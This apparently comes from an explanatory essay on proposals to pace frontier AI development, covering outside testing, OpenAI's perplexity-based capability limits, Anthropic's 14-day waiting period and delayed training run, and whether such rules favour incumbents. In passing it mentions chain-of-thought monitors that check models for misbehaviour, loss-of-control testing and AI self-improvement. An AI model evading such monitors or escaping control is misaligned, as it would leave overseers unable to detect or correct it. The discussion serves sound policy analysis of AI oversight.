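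### Measurement by outsiders

Developers have an incentive to test less thoroughly when a positive result would cost them money. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds. They cite Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, a result that Google itself announced.

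In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal assigns the testing to government agencies or licensed third parties and adds national security to the risks tested. Regulators could then block training or internal use as well as release.

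Outside tests take time, and the buffer has to allow for it. If an outside assessor needs six weeks to confirm a result, the 14-hour trigger has to fall to about 11 hours, which causes more false alarms. Outside testing would also give more people access to dangerous models and to the methods for drawing out their abilities. An assessor that depends on the developer for its next contract may not be very independent, so it matters who chooses and pays the assessor.

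### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals for slowing AI development at agreed points. OpenAI suggested a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. This limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI also suggested a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

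Its proposed measure, perplexity, comes from the way developers train language models. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the one that actually comes next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

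OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the values he disclosed. The last column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

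| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, after an upgrade | 47% |
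| 0.68 to 0.7 | New abilities, not yet known | About 50% |

These differences look small, so a perplexity limit would need precise measurement. Its advantage over tests of particular dangers is that it can give a warning before anyone knows what to test for. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. If log-perplexity fell by 0.01 a month, and tests and safeguards again took three months each, a trigger protecting against a danger at 0.7 would have to be set at 0.76, a level one of OpenAI's models has already reached. The rate is invented, but the example shows how little room a buffer might leave.

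Pachocki himself lists four problems with perplexity, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test data, so their numbers aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress made after the main training run, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible value, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence.

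The third problem is probably the most serious for a threshold. A developer close to the limit could stop improving its base model and work on reasoning instead, which would make its products more dangerous without crossing the limit. Developers can similarly use distillation to stay below a compute threshold. Using other evaluations alongside perplexity, as OpenAI suggests, should catch some of this.

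Perplexity may still be better than compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect many of those gains, which a compute threshold would miss.

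Pachocki wants developers to stop at the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce a rush of advances in training as soon as 2027.

This is a separate condition for lifting a response, but it is unfinished. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the plan didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The 30 November text didn't add these details, and it set no first limit and no penalty. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published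 values because they come from its internal code. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that the plan was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. To pace the frontier, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He does not give values for the thresholds.

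As a speed limit, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it.

Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the old one, but the company must wait w days before using it and continues research with the old model in the meantime. If developing the next generation would take more than w days with the old model, the wait adds w(1 − 1/m) days to the development time.

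| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait has little effect while models give little extra help, but slows development substantially when they help a lot. This is a good property for a trigger because the burden grows with the danger. If AI systems could do the research almost instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic's current rule is therefore a weak defence against the fastest form of self-improvement, though the company says it may lengthen the period.

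The legal version would cover models that are much more capable than earlier ones. If that meant 50% better than the previous model, a developer could release five models, each 10% better than the last, and never have to wait, even though the fifth would be 61% better than the starting point. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed reference, as OpenAI does when it measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

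### The delayed training run

Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one.

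The delay seems to have been useful, but no threshold triggered it, since no measured quantity had passed a published value. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training begins. Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and a method that makes models easier to control may well make them more capable too.

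Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement more credible, though it means the delay wasn't new on 30 November. An embedded evaluator could settle such doubts by confirming the planned date, the actual date and the work done in between.

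### Whether such rules favour incumbents

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he calls the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to match "woefully inadequate".

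Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries that the rules would let incumbents write the regulations and shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his reason is that only frontier companies can afford the necessary lawyers. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could block a model.

Le Pogam has a point that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Duties that cost $10 million a year take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a company with $100 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which protects most start-ups, but the few about to catch up with the leaders would take on the full duties just as they became serious competitors. Graded duties and publicly funded tests would help these companies.

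The objection applies less to the waiting period. A company behind the frontier could keep using its newest model for research while the leader had to wait before using a better one, which would tend to narrow the leader's advantage. Incumbents would benefit more from influence over the measurements. For example, if developers adopted perplexity on OpenAI's test data as the shared standard, OpenAI would know that data far better than any newcomer and could be the first to learn how to avoid crossing the limit.
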